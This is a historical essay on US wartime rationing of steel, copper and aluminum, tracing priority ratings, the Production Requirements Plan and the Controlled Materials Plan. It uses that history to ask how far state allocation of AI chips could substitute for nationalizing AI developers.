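# The Controlled Materials Plan of the Second World War and the State Allocation of AI Chips

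## Scarce metals, fixed prices and the War Production Board

Under the Controlled Materials Plan, the United States government rationed steel, copper and aluminum among its war programs from 1943 to 1945. Officials in Washington decided how many tons the Army, the Navy, the merchant shipbuilders and the civilian economy could each have in a given period. The mills that made the metal stayed privately owned, as did most of the firms that turned it into tanks and aircraft. Historians still disagree about how much the plan achieved. AI chips, the processors that firms use to train and run AI models, are scarce too. A government that wants control over AI development could ration the chips and the computing time they supply, or it could nationalize the developers by taking the firms or their main assets into state ownership. The wartime plan gives some idea of how far rationing can substitute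 for state ownership.

### Why the metals ran short

American industry had spare capacity when war broke out in Europe in 1939. President Franklin Roosevelt had asked a panel of businessmen that August to survey the nation's resources, and they told him that steel and aluminum needed no new capacity (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996, *The Paradox of Planning*). Metal ran short before labor did. Five million Americans were still out of work at the end of 1941 (Gropman, 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*), but by the summer of that year sheet steel was so scarce that the federal price administrator, Leon Henderson, asked the states to save their license plates, according to *Defense*, the weekly bulletin of the government's Office for Emergency Management.

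In January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 the next, with similar increases in tanks, guns and merchant ships. American factories had built 3,100 aircraft in 1937. Nearly everything he asked for needed steel, copper or aluminum, and usually all three.

Cutting civilian production only partly eased the shortage. The car industry had used about 13 percent of the country's copper and 10 percent of its aluminum before the government stopped car production in February 1942. But the same companies went on to make tanks, aircraft engines and machine guns, which needed the same metals. New mills took time to build, and building them used steel. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the war agencies, scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, stopped for short periods in the summer and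 fall of 1942 because materials had not arrived.

### Why price could not settle it

In peacetime, a copper shortage raises the price, so users who can manage without copper stop buying it and mines have a reason to produce more. The government prevented this in the summer of 1941 by setting a price ceiling of 12 cents a pound. In January 1942 Congress passed the Emergency Price Control Act. Government lawyers later defended the Act's maximum prices in court in their *Memorandum for the United States*.

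Bernard Baruch, who had headed the War Industries Board in the First World War, spent the interwar years arguing that in the next war the state should fix prices and let a single powerful bureau decide who got what. Fear of inflation was one reason to agree with him. Another was that the biggest rival bidders for metal were now branches of the same government, with ample funds. By March 1942 the munitions program came to more than $140 billion, and Congress had already voted the funds for nearly all of that year's needs and many that reached past 1943. If the Army and the Navy had bid against each other for copper, the Treasury would have paid higher prices for both, and neither service would have had much reason to drop out. Donald Nelson, who ran war production from 1942, wrote afterwards that the hardest lesson of 1941 was that "a lot of money was not enough."

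But at the ceiling price of 12 cents a pound, buyers wanted more copper than there was, and someone had to choose among them. If the state did not choose, sellers would, and buyers would put their effort into getting served first. Landon-Lane and Rockoff list the usual results of fixed prices without rationing: firms hoard, waste time hunting for supplies and bribe the people who have them. Price control therefore created a second job, allocating the metal. From August 1941, Henderson's office controlled prices, while separate production agencies allocated materials.

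### The War Production Board gives away the contracts

Roosevelt created the War Production Board by executive order on January 16, 1942. It took over from two earlier bodies with confused lines of command, and it lasted until November 3, 1945, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. Nelson, its chairman, had been the chief merchandising executive of Sears, the largest distributing firm in the world, and few people knew better which American factory made what. On paper, he could direct war procurement and production, set priorities, and allocate materials and plants, while the other members of the Board could only advise him. The Board could also compel any American producer to accept a war order. Within six months it had about 18,000 employees.

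Nelson gave up a large part of this authority almost at once. In March and April 1942 he issued orders that let the Army and the Navy place their own contracts without the Board's prior approval. He also let them issue priority ratings, the government rankings that determined which orders a supplier filled first.

Senator Harry Truman's committee on the defense program criticized Nelson for this about a year later, arguing that he could have taken over all military buying and avoided many of his later troubles. Gropman finds the criticism too easy. The services had always bought their own weapons and would have fought hard to keep doing so during a war, and it is doubtful that a board of manufacturers should have been choosing weapons anyway. Landon-Lane and Rockoff add that the Board had no staff able to judge the flood of military contracts. These are good excuses, but the Board was still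 in charge of the supply of metal while other people decided how much metal the country would try to use.

The services often used their freedom to sign contracts for far more than manufacturers could make with the materials available, and manufacturers overstated their needs to be sure of getting something. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, quoted by HistoryNet, compared the scene to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone." The War Department ordered factories that nobody needed, and locomotive works switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more.

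### The feasibility dispute

Nelson had set up a small Planning Committee to anticipate such trouble. Its chairman, Robert Nathan, was a 33-year-old economist who had worked his way through the University of Pennsylvania partly by selling stockings (*Time*, "Nelson's Brain Boys," 1942). Simon Kuznets, an economist best known for measuring national income, headed its research section.

The committee asked how large a share of the whole economy could go to war. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record that Nathan presented an analysis at the first meeting, on February 20, 1942. According to the analysis, the country could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942, out of a national income of $105 to $110 billion, and $60 billion in 1943, out of about $125 billion.

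The programs exceeded $40 billion, though estimates of their size varied. Nathan's committee put scheduled output for 1942 at $47 billion, up from $35 billion two months earlier. *Full Tide of War* gives a total of about $60 billion for the service programs that the Board added up in January, and notes that the list was incomplete. On February 1 the Army's program alone stood at $62 billion.

Kuznets argued in a memo of March 1942 that setting the target too high would do harm, whereas many people in Washington thought an ambitious goal did none and probably made everyone work harder. The committee pressed Kuznets's view on Nelson from that month on. To see how the harm arises, suppose that ten shipyards each need 15 tons of plate to finish a ship and the mill has 100 tons. If the mill supplies six yards in full, they finish six ships. If it gives every yard 10 tons, they finish none, and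 all the steel sits in incomplete hulls.

Officials found steel in certain shipyards that the builders could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines. Supply officers pushed to finish goods in 1942 that would have sat in storage for two years. Excess demand also spread back through the supply chain. A contractor with an impossible order hired workers and ordered machinery to expand, his suppliers did the same, and the machine-tool makers found that they could not fill their orders without expanding too. The new factories consumed steel and labor that the existing ones lacked, and some had no prospect of getting the raw materials to run. Meanwhile, firms got ahead on the items that were easy to make and fell behind on the hard ones. Much of the surplus was wasted, since a tank, for example, is useless without an engine.

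Still, the defenders of high goals had a case, because the estimates were rough and too low. American industry beat the committee's estimate for 1942 by about 10 percent. By October the Board thought the country could manage $75 billion in 1943, up from $60 billion in the February analysis. Gropman notes that Nelson also doubted whether industry could supply the armed forces of 10.8 million that Roosevelt announced, and that industry went on to supply forces more than a million larger. But a 10 percent error on $40 billion is $4 billion, and the services had asked for some $20 billion too much.

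On October 6, 1942, Nathan presented the Board with his committee's finding that the programs for 1943 added up to $115 billion and could not be met. At the meetings that followed, generals, admirals and under secretaries defended their programs and asked for deeper cuts in civilian goods instead. On October 13 the Board resolved to tell the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that the total was impossible, citing shortages of copper, alloy steel and aluminum among the limits. Nelson wrote to the Joint Chiefs on October 19 with lower figures than Nathan's. He put military requirements for 1943 at about $92 billion, or $97 billion with the arrears from 1942, against a capacity of roughly $75 billion, an excess of at least $17 billion. Part of the difference between his figures and Nathan's $115 billion may be soldiers' pay and food, which the committee had left out of its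 munitions figures in February.

Nelson asked the services to postpone delivery of some weapons until 1944, rather than cancel them, and to say which delays would hurt least. Roosevelt's "must" programs (aircraft, merchant ships, escort vessels and supplies for Russia) were to keep their priority, so the delays had to fall on other programs. The Army's program for 1942 had already fallen from $62 billion to $38 billion by the end of May, then risen to $40 billion in September. On November 12 it came down to $31 billion, but with only seven weeks of the year left, this cut mostly brought the target into line with what the factories had managed to make.

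Kuznets wanted lower totals, but he also told the committee in late October that it was unsound to divide materials among the agencies unless someone could check each request against a production schedule. Even when a yearly total is feasible, the copper needed in March may not arrive until June.

### What the law allowed

Congress had gradually built up the legal power to ration. An act of June 28, 1940 let the president put Army and Navy orders ahead of private and export orders, but it covered only the sequence of deliveries. An act of May 31, 1941 let him also favor orders from friendly governments, orders from subcontractors and others important to defense, such as housing near war plants. It also let him allocate scarce materials in the public interest. *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, an earlier chapter of the Budget Bureau's history, uses aluminum to explain the difference. The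 president could now decide whether the metal went into juke boxes or cooking utensils, even though both were civilian products.

The U.S. Congress restated and strengthened these powers in Title III of the Second War Powers Act of March 27, 1942. Once the president was satisfied that defense needs would cause a shortage of any material or facility, he could allocate it "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary. He could require firms to accept defense orders and fill them before other work, and his officials could inspect their books and premises. A willful violation carried a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A firm that broke a private contract because it had obeyed an allocation order owed no damages, even if a court later found the order invalid.

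Other titles of the same act dealt with taking property outright. Title II let the War and Navy Departments condemn land together with the equipment on it and move in immediately. Title VI required just compensation, under the Fifth Amendment, for anything the president requisitioned. Title III has no compensation clause, so under the act the government had to pay a manufacturer for taking his factory but not for cutting off his copper.

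### Customer, allocator, owner

A government can act toward an industry as a customer, an allocator or an owner. It is a customer when it buys what the industry makes, as the Army did when it bought trucks from car companies. It is an allocator when it decides who may receive a scarce input and how much, whether or not it owns the input. The War Production Board did this in October 1942, when it approved an oil pipeline to the East Coast that would use steel some officials wanted for repairing tank cars and barges. It is an owner when the plant belongs to the state, as with the synthetic rubber works that the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body, was building that year.

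In 1942 Washington was doing all of this at once, sometimes with the same firm, but the powers differ in what they can control. An allocator can stop a use of copper across the whole country without entering a factory, and the 1942 act also let it move a chosen order to the front of the queue. It has much less say over who runs a plant, how carefully they work, or what they do with the metal once they have it. An owner can give orders about all of that, but has to pay for the firm and manage it. Someone who wants the state to take over AI developers presumably wants some of the owner's powers. The question is which of them a government could get by controlling the supply of chips and computing time, and when that control would make owning the developers unnecessary.

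## Priority ratings and plant-by-plant rationing, 1940 to 1942

The federal government first tried to manage the shortage with priority ratings. A rating set an order's place in line but did not allot it any metal, and the law of June 1940 authorized only this kind of ranking. The system was easy to start because officials did not need to know how much steel went into a destroyer or which mill would roll it. American defense contracts still carry such ratings, now called DO and DX.

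### The rating scale

The first scale used the letters A, B and C, each with ten grades, according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff. A supplier had to finish A-1 work before A-2 work, and so on down the scale.

The A grades soon covered much more than weapons. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942) gives the list in force in December 1941, when the office ran defense production before the War Production Board took over. Military goods, merchant ships and the machinery for making them were rated A-1. Fire engines, freight cars and locomotives were rated A-2 to A-5. Farm machinery, medical supplies and insecticides were rated A-6 to A-10, and almost any factory could use an A-10 rating to buy spare parts.

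Officials gave so many orders the top rating, A-1, that they split it into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. Landon-Lane and Rockoff date the split to November 1941, but a military directive of August 20 that year already used the new grades, so the split probably came earlier. By February 1942 officials had added a higher grade, AA. By July they had divided it into AA-1, AA-2 and so on, and by September they had added AAA above those. A-1 orders had once been filled first, but by the fall of 1942 even an A-1-a order ranked below AAA and every grade of AA.

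Army and Navy officers issued most of the military ratings themselves, following the *Priorities Instructions* (1942) of the Army and Navy Munitions Board, a joint body that coordinated buying for the two services. The officer who placed a contract looked up the item in a directive and wrote the listed grade on a certificate. A 20-millimeter aircraft gun, for example, got an A-1-a. Officers could assign grades from A-1-a to A-1-j without permission, as long as they followed the directive. To go higher than the listed grade, an officer had to apply to the Munitions Board and name the competing orders that were blocking his. Only the War Production Board could authorize an AA rating. The Coast Guard, the Panama Canal, the draft administration and friendly foreign governments used the same certificates.

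A civilian manufacturer had to apply to the Office of Production Management for a rating on each purchase, and the office received several thousand applications a day. The staff responsible for the product looked at each one, and a review section then checked that similar activities were getting similar ratings. To reduce paperwork, officials gave some industries blanket ratings. An approved airframe plant could mark all its orders for airframe materials A-1-d without applying for each rating.

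A priority rating helped a contractor only if its suppliers could use it too. A shipyard with a rated contract needed pumps, the pump maker needed motors, and the motor maker needed copper wire. Each firm therefore extended the rating to its own suppliers, "down to the most remote supplier," in the words of the Army and Navy Munitions Board. One order for raw material was the sixty-fourth subcontract in its chain, according to a January 1943 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional society for naval officers.

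Until March 15, 1942, a contractor who wanted to extend a military rating needed an officer to countersign the form. After that, he certified on his own purchase order that the rating applied and mailed the officer a copy. The contractor could use the rating only for materials that would go into the finished product, or to bring his stocks back up to a working minimum. The officer then compared the goods, quantities, dates and grade on the order with the contract, and could have the order revoked if they did not match.

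A supplier had to accept a rated order even if it delayed work he had already promised to other customers. If two orders clashed, he gave priority to the higher-rated one, but only as far as necessary to meet its delivery date. If the ratings were equal, the order with the earlier delivery date came first, and if the dates were also equal, the order that had received its rating first did. He could keep goods already finished for an order rated A-10 or better, and work that was within 15 days of completion, unless the new order carried an AA rating.

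### When every order is urgent

Suppose a mill makes 100 tons of steel a month and three buyers each place a top-rated order for 50 tons. If the mill ships to two of them and sends the third nothing, it has obeyed every rule. The third buyer has the same rating as the others but cannot tell from it whether any steel will arrive. If another 150 tons of top-rated orders come in every month, the mill falls 50 tons further behind each time. After six months it owes 300 tons of top-rated steel, which is three months' output, and a buyer with the second-best rating has received nothing.

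Priorities inflation occurs when so many orders carry the highest rating that the rating loses its value. Landon-Lane and Rockoff write that the A-1 rating became a "hunting license" for materials. Its holder could look for steel but had no claim on any particular ton.

Before the United States entered the war, A ratings had nearly stopped distinguishing one copper buyer from another, because almost all the copper went to orders that had one. In November 1941, orders rated between A-1 and A-10 received 97.5 percent of the copper under government allocation. The Office of Production Management calculated that if this continued, A-rated orders would take 1,708,000 of the 1,752,000 tons it expected for 1942, leaving 44,000 tons for everyone else. The country had used about a million tons in 1940. The calculation did not include the larger programs that followed Pearl Harbor.

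The higher grades also lost their value as more orders received them. According to the official history of the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that built the atomic bomb, the project received an AA-3 rating in July 1942. Early in 1943 it urgently needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80 percent of the company's orders were already rated AA-1. The project had to raise its order to AAA to get the equipment on time.

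### Why people over-rated their orders

Landon-Lane and Rockoff explain much of the inflation of priority ratings by officers' wish to avoid blame. An officer who rated a contract too low might hold up a ship, and his superiors would know whose contract it was. If he rated it too high, the delay fell on someone else's order, perhaps at a mill he had never heard of. *Full Tide of War* puts more weight on loyalty. Supply officers were determined to finish their own programs, and few knew or cared much about anyone else's.

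An officer could assign a lower grade than the directive listed if he thought the goods would still arrive on time, and the handbook explained how to record this on the certificate. But he gained nothing by assigning a lower grade, and he risked late delivery.

Prime contractors tended to put an A-1 rating on every subcontract for similar reasons, since a firm without steel would have idle workers and fall behind on its contract.

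Some civilian industries had a better case for higher ratings. A low rating was supposed to mean only a longer wait, but once top-rated orders took everything a factory could make, low-rated orders went unfilled. The U.S. Naval Institute article gives the example of two generators, one for a warship and one for a summer resort that never gets its generator, which is no great loss. But railroads also had lower ratings than the munitions they carried, and they could not put off repairs for the whole war. They and similar industries pressed for higher ratings. Each request may have been reasonable, but each one that succeeded added to the number of orders with top ratings.

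The government punished abuses. It barred a maker of silk stockings from priority help and shut down all of another firm's aluminum operations. But ratings could inflate without anyone breaking a rule. The officer who checked a purchase order compared it with the contract behind it, but had no way to compare all the contracts with what the mills could produce. Since the military programs for 1942 were far too large, highly rated orders would have exceeded the supply of metal even if every officer had followed the directive exactly.

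Finer grades could not solve this, because they only changed which buyers went without steel. Suppose officials divide the illustrative mill's 150 tons of top-rated orders into 60 tons of A-1-a, 50 tons of A-1-b and 40 tons of A-1-c. The ratings work again for a while. The A-1-a buyers get all their steel, the A-1-b buyers get 40 of their 50 tons, and the A-1-c buyers get none, so the mill is still 50 tons short. But the A-1-c buyers now have a strong reason to ask for an A-1-a rating. If they and the A-1-b buyers get one, the mill has 150 tons of A-1-a orders and officials need a higher grade.

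Buyers could also compete on delivery dates, because when two orders had the same rating, the one with the earlier date went first. The Munitions Board treated an unnecessarily early date as grounds for canceling a certificate, but almost all supply officers still asked for earlier dates than they needed.

AAA kept its value better than the grades below it, probably because so few people could use it. In the bomb project, a single liaison officer in Washington authorized each AAA rating and had to report it to the Army's supply command and the War Production Board within 24 hours. From October 1944 to February 1945, the Manhattan District used $9 million of AAA ratings, or 41 percent of the total. The rest of the Army used $5 million and all other claimants $8 million. These amounts were tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars of munitions produced each year. A top grade can work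 if someone keeps it rare by limiting its use, but the ordinary ratings had no such limit.

### A queue and a ration

Unlike a queue, which only sets the order in which buyers are served, a ration sets how much each one gets. Under a ration, officials would give the three buyers at the mill claims to a total of 100 tons, perhaps split 40, 35 and 25. All three would get less than they wanted, but they would know this before the month began and could cut their production plans to fit. The U.S. Naval Institute article criticizes the ratings as "entirely qualitative and not quantitative," because nobody asked how much material each grade would need or could have.

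A queue is a reasonable way to handle a short delay, because everyone in line eventually gets served. It works badly when the shortage lasts for years and new people keep joining at the front.

Ratings were still useful once the totals were under control, as *Interrelated methods distribution materials and fabricated parts* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943) argued. Suppose that the Navy has carefully scheduled valves for its escort ships, and the rubber program has done the same for its new plants. Both orders may still reach the same valve factory in the same week, and someone has to decide which goes first. A ration can entitle both buyers to their valves that quarter without deciding the order of delivery. It therefore makes sense to use a ration to set the quantity for each quarter and a rating to set the sequence within it.

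Officials had already begun to ration some materials one at a time. By December 1941 the Office of Production Management had orders in force for several dozen, including aluminum, copper and steel. The mildest orders limited stocks and required producers to fill war orders first. Under stricter ones, such as the order for neoprene, a synthetic rubber, officials gave each user a specific amount every month. They also cut demand directly by limiting how much manufacturers could make. From August to December 1941, large refrigerator makers could produce only 55 percent of their average earlier sales, and small firms 71 percent.

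Because different offices controlled different metals, a factory could get one and not another. The Naval Institute's January article gives the example of an electric motor, for which one office might release the aluminum for the rotor while another refused the copper for the wiring. The manufacturer could not build the motor, and nobody else could use the aluminum he held. These special allocations also undermined the ratings. Agencies with urgent programs requested them to avoid waiting in line, and eventually so many agencies had one that little metal remained for rated orders.

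### The Production Requirements Plan

The Production Requirements Plan was an attempt to ration all the scarce materials together, plant by plant. Each plant reported its orders, stocks and needs to Washington, and officials there decided how much of each material the plant could buy.

The idea began with makers of standard parts such as ball bearings, nuts and bolts. A company building a generator for the Navy could not wait for its rating to be passed to the bearing maker and then to the steel mill, so the bearing maker had to buy steel before it knew who would want the bearings. Officials therefore let these firms report how much steel they had used and what ratings their customers' orders had carried. If the figures looked reasonable, officials allowed the firm to use certain ratings for certain quantities of steel.

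Under the full plan, a plant filed one application every quarter. Its managers listed what they planned to make, the materials they would need, their recent consumption, their stocks and the ratings on the orders they held. Officials compared the request with the plant's stocks and general policy, then authorized the plant to use a given rating for a given amount of each material.

Suppose a pump factory will use 90 tons of copper next quarter. It has 60 tons in its yard and wants to end the quarter with a working stock of 20, so it needs to buy 50. Under the old system, its managers might have put their rating on an order for 90 tons, and an officer who saw only the order and the contract might not have objected. Under the plan, the rating covered at most 50 tons, and less if copper was short.

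So the plan kept the ratings but attached a quantity to them. It also stopped prime contractors, who had been one source of the inflation, from issuing ratings for raw materials. Because the same officials decided on all of a plant's materials at once, they could avoid sending it steel without copper.

The Board had good reason to ask the plants, rather than the armed services or the mills, because a plant could report how much material it needed, where and when. The Navy knew which ships it wanted, but not how much copper Westinghouse would waste in making a motor or how many months ahead it needed the metal. The mills knew how much they were shipping and to whom, but often not what the metal was for. By adding up the plants' reports, the Board could compare the demand for each material with the supply. Its Requirements Committee, which divided materials among the war programs, could then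 set totals that the country could meet, and the staff could apportion them among the plants.

Officials started the plan as an experiment in December 1941. Some accounts give the middle of 1942 as the date it became compulsory, while *Full Tide of War* gives October. The War Production Board had rules for the plan by the summer, since its *Priorities regulation 11, as amended June 22, 1942* (1942) revises earlier ones. Most likely, the Board made reporting compulsory around the middle of the year, and the plan first fully governed what the larger firms could buy in the quarter beginning in October, though the date of the regulation does not prove this.

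The compulsory plan covered some 10,000 of the larger war contractors, according to *Full Tide of War*. The U.S. Naval Institute article gives a figure of about 30,000 reports a quarter, covering about 95 percent of war industry's needs for basic materials. The two figures may be consistent, since contractors applied separately for each plant and a large company could have many plants.

The reports also showed the government that many firms were holding far more material than they needed. The rules already barred firms from accepting deliveries that took their stocks above a practicable working minimum, and barred suppliers from knowingly making such deliveries. But suppliers seldom knew how much their customers had in stock, and officers checking single purchase orders usually did not know either. Now the Board had each plant's stocks and expected use on the same form. It could make a firm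 use up its surplus before buying more, which left metal for other plants without any new mine or mill. *Full Tide of War*, which is otherwise unenthusiastic about the plan, says that it helped production in many places.

### Two explanations of its failure

Some large industrialists attacked the plan as unworkable, as did the main government buyers, especially the Army Service Forces, which handled the Army's supplies. The press agreed. *Time* wrote in November 1942 that the plan had strangled itself in red tape.

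The Army had a stake in this argument. Under the plan, civilians at the Board decided how much steel an Army contractor could buy. The services wanted a fixed share of each metal to distribute to their contractors themselves. *Full Tide of War* describes the move away from the plan as one way military leaders pursued control of the economy after Roosevelt refused to give it to them outright.

But the critics also had a serious point about the information in the reports. The Board could see that a factory wanted copper for motors, but often not whether the motors were going into patrol planes or washing machines. Some manufacturers did not know themselves. Many had no separate records for ordnance work, and a few did not realize they were doing any. If officials cut off a factory because most of its products were unimportant, they might also stop the small part of its output that a weapon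 depended on. Strategists could choose between destroyers and tanks, but could not easily turn that choice into decisions about 30,000 plants.

The Board tried to fix this with a code that showed which agency or program an order was for, and each firm was supposed to pass the code on to its suppliers. Some chains had dozens of firms, so the code would take a long time to reach the last supplier. The Naval Institute article credits the plan with real merit but calls the time needed to understand, analyze and process the reports perhaps the plan's most serious weakness.

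David Novick, Melvin Anshen and William Truppner gave a different explanation in *Wartime Production Controls* (1949). As Landon-Lane and Rockoff summarize it, the plan's staff was too small and had too little time to get organized, and some people inside the Board opposed the plan.

The workload makes this plausible. Although thirty thousand reports a quarter meant fewer documents than several thousand applications a day, each report covered every scarce material a plant used, including a long list of chemicals, and the staff had to process them all on the same quarterly timetable. If the staff fell behind, plants would start the quarter without knowing what they could buy.

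The plan also had very little time to work. In September 1942 Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had come from the Army and Navy Munitions Board, took charge of the War Production Board's materials program. He immediately began work on a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, which the War Production Board announced on November 2. By then the old plan had been compulsory for about a month if it became so in October, or was in its second quarter if it became so in July.

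Novick and his coauthors are therefore probably right that the plan never had a fair trial. With more clerks and another year, the Board might have processed the reports on time and got the code to most suppliers. But clerks in Washington could not have found out what a motor was for when its manufacturer did not know. That information had to come from the agency that had ordered the ship or tank, through every firm in between.

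## How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The War Production Board built the Controlled Materials Plan around the chain of contracts. Each firm worked out how much steel, copper and aluminum an order would take and told its customer. The customer added its own needs and passed the total up the chain until it reached the agency that wanted the ship or tank. Permission to buy the metal then went down the same chain. Officials in Washington no longer had to find out what most motor parts or tank parts were for, because the firm that ordered a part also passed on permission to buy the metal for it.

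### Eberstadt's compromise

Eberstadt put the plan together in about six weeks, largely from other people's proposals. According to *Full Tide of War*, a Board committee on steel returned from England and recommended on September 22, 1942, that the United States adopt the British system of steel allocation. A group of automobile engineers wanted to give each main contractor warrants for the critical materials and parts his war contracts required. The armed services wanted a fixed percentage of each metal to distribute to their own contractors. Eberstadt met behind locked doors with these groups and British advisers who had flown over, and worked out a compromise.

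The services got blocks of metal to distribute, but the Board set the size of each block every quarter after seeing an itemized claim. The plan largely kept the engineers' warrants in the form of allotment numbers. A contractor received a number with his share of metal and could pass the number on to his suppliers.

Nelson announced the plan on November 2, 1942. Eight days later, the Office of War Information's weekly bulletin, *Victory* (1942), published a full description. The War Production Board's *General Instructions on Bills of Materials* (1942) gave manufacturers detailed directions on November 14, and its *Controlled materials plan, CMP regulations nos. 1 and 2* (1943) set out the regulations on January 12, 1943. The plan took partial effect on April 1 and full effect on July 1. In the meantime, the Board ran schools in Washington and around the country to teach officials, officers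 and businessmen the procedure.

The controlled materials were carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminum, in the forms that mills and foundries ship, such as sheet, bar, wire, tube and castings. Eberstadt chose to steer production through a few metals that nearly every war product needed, rather than through contracts, finance, electric power, transport or labor. He expected almost everything else to adjust once he controlled those metals. Other materials stayed under priority ratings, though the Board could add them to the plan later.

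### Bills of materials

A bill of materials listed what a manufacturer needed to make one unit of a product, including the metal that would end up as scrap. The War Production Board gave manufacturers a sample bill for an imaginary Victory Corporation with an order for 100 guns. Each finished gun tube weighs 825 pounds, but the factory needs 2,500 pounds of alloy steel to make it. A manufacturer who planned from the finished weight would have requested a third of the steel required. Making the breech block wastes much less, with 150 pounds of steel bar yielding a 125-pound part. The tubes for 100 guns take 250,000 pounds of steel, and ten more tubes, apparently spares, take another 25,000.

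The gross figure was supposed to include reasonable allowances, based on experience, for processing losses, rejected parts, testing and spoilage. It covered only materials that went into the product, so a factory left out its grinding wheels and lubricants.

The Board called a firm that received metal from an agency, usually the main contractor, a prime consumer. A firm that received metal from another firm, usually a subcontractor, was a secondary consumer. The prime consumer had to produce a bill of materials for the whole product, including the parts it bought from others. To do this, it had to collect figures from its subcontractors and send them copies of the instructions so that everyone counted the same way. If a later design change substantially altered a month's needs, the prime consumer had to send in a revised bill.

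This was a lot of work, and the Board allowed some shortcuts. For small assemblies bought from a supplier, one bill could cover several models that differed only in minor details. A firm could estimate the metal in tiny parts as a group if it noted its method. The form also covered nickel, rubber, wood and other materials outside the plan, but the Board told firms not to delay their figures for the controlled metals while they worked out the rest.

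The bill also listed lead times, the number of months between the mill's delivery of the metal and the government's acceptance of the finished product. For a steel forging in a gun, the lead time covered forging, heat treatment, machining, assembly, testing and all the transport in between. If that took five months, steel for guns due in September had to leave the mill in April. When a product took a long time to build, the manufacturer listed separately how much metal it needed at each stage.

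Lead times dealt with part of Kuznets's complaint that a factory could lack copper in the month it needed it even when the yearly total was feasible. They also let officials spot metal requested too early, such as the steel that had reached some shipyards 18 months before the builders could use it.

### From claims to allotments

A claimant agency was a government body that requested controlled materials for its programs and divided what it received. At first there were seven: the War Department, the Navy Department, the Maritime Commission, a unit at Wright Field that handled all aircraft, the Lend-Lease administration, the Board of Economic Warfare and the War Production Board's own Office of Civilian Supply. By August 1943 the U.S. Naval Institute counted fourteen, including the Department of Agriculture, the National Housing Agency and the offices in charge of rubber, petroleum and transportation.

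The new claimants mattered because a program without one had nobody to request metal on its behalf. The Office of Civilian Supply, directed by the price administrator, Leon Henderson, represented every producer that no other agency did. When a reporter asked Henderson in November 1942 how the ordinary person would fare over the next 18 months, he replied that consumer durable goods, including housing, would be limited to 1.5 percent of the country's steel and under 1 percent of its copper.

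To prepare a claim, an agency took the gross weights on its bills of materials, multiplied them by the number of guns or ships it wanted, and used the lead times to assign the metal to the right quarter. It listed its needs for production, construction, and maintenance and repairs separately. It also had to estimate its needs for later quarters, so the Requirements Committee could look about 18 months ahead. Gropman writes that this was the first time in the war the armed services' buyers had to relate their future demands to long-term strategy.

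The claims went to the committee and to the Board's branches for steel, copper and aluminum. The branches compared them with the expected supply, using information from committees of industry representatives, and tried to settle what they could before the Requirements Committee met. The Office of War Information published this timetable for the first cycle, which covered metal for the second quarter of 1943:

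| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November and December 1942 | Agencies collect bills of materials from prime consumers |
| January 1, 1943 | Agencies submit their claims |
| January 15 | Metal branches finish comparing claims with supply |
| February 1 | Requirements Committee divides the metal among the agencies |
| February and early March | Agencies make allotments to prime consumers, who divide them with secondary consumers |
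| March 15 | Users have placed their orders for April delivery |

The Requirements Committee had one member from each claimant agency and one from the State Department. Under the Board's instructions, the committee's chairman, Eberstadt, made its decisions. The other members did not vote, but they advised him and argued for their shares. An agency that lost could appeal to the full Board or to Nelson. Nelson told reporters that the committee would follow the instructions of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when the services had competing claims, and that the choice of weapons remained a military matter.

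After a reorganization on November 11, which he had drafted, Eberstadt also supervised the branches that carried out these decisions. So one man heard the claims, divided the metal and gave orders to the officials who dealt with the mills.

An allotment was a fixed quantity of metal that an agency or firm could receive in a stated period. If the Navy received less steel than it had claimed, it had to cut or delay programs to stay within its allotment. Fixed allotments changed the incentive to ask for too much. Under the ratings, an officer who rated a contract too high delayed another order that he would probably never hear about. On the Requirements Committee, an extra ton for the Navy came out of another agency's share, and that agency's representative was in the room and could object.

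The Board let each agency distribute up to 105 percent of its monthly allotment, hoping that a few extra orders would push the mills to produce more. The rule rested on the same argument for ambitious goals that Kuznets had opposed, but it limited the excess to 5 percent.

Agencies could also promise metal for later quarters before the committee had divided it. They could promise up to 80 percent of their current allotment for the next quarter, 60 percent for the one after, and 40 percent for each quarter beyond that. An agency with 100,000 tons for the second quarter of 1943 could promise its contractors 80,000 tons for the third and 60,000 for the fourth. This let a shipyard plan well ahead while the Board kept enough metal uncommitted to respond if the war changed.

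### At the mill

A prime consumer received an allotment number with its allotment, put the number on its orders for metal, and gave it to its suppliers to put on theirs. The Office of War Information described these numbers as "a right to receive delivery," whereas a priority rating had only determined which orders were filled first.

Each buyer still had to find a mill that would take the order. The Board's metal branches sent most producers a monthly production directive setting how much of each form and shape to make. This was necessary because a shipyard that needs plate cannot use wire, so the country could run short of plate even when the total balanced in tons. Gropman counts 13 categories of carbon steel, 10 of alloy steel and 21 of aluminum, as well as several classes of copper products.

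A mill had to immediately refuse any orders beyond the capacity that the branch had specified and notify the branch, where an official could see the order books of other mills. Under the ratings, by contrast, a mill could keep accepting more top-rated orders than it could fill. A buyer with an allotment number who could not place an order could ask the branch to help find a mill. The branches monitored orders and shipments to see whether the metal was going out as planned.

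Once the committee had divided the supply of controlled metals, every approved program had an equal claim on the mills, whether the steel was for a destroyer or a freight car. Ratings did not affect who received the metals. Gropman calls this the revolutionary step in the plan. But the services did not regard all their programs as equal, and at times some work, such as building landing craft for the invasion of France, was more urgent than the rest.

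Contractors still needed ratings to buy rubber, chemicals, pumps and everything else outside the plan, so each firm received a rating along with its allotment number. The allotment number broke ties between orders with the same rating. An AA-3 order with an allotment number ranked above an AA-3 order without one, but below an order with the next higher rating, AA-2X.

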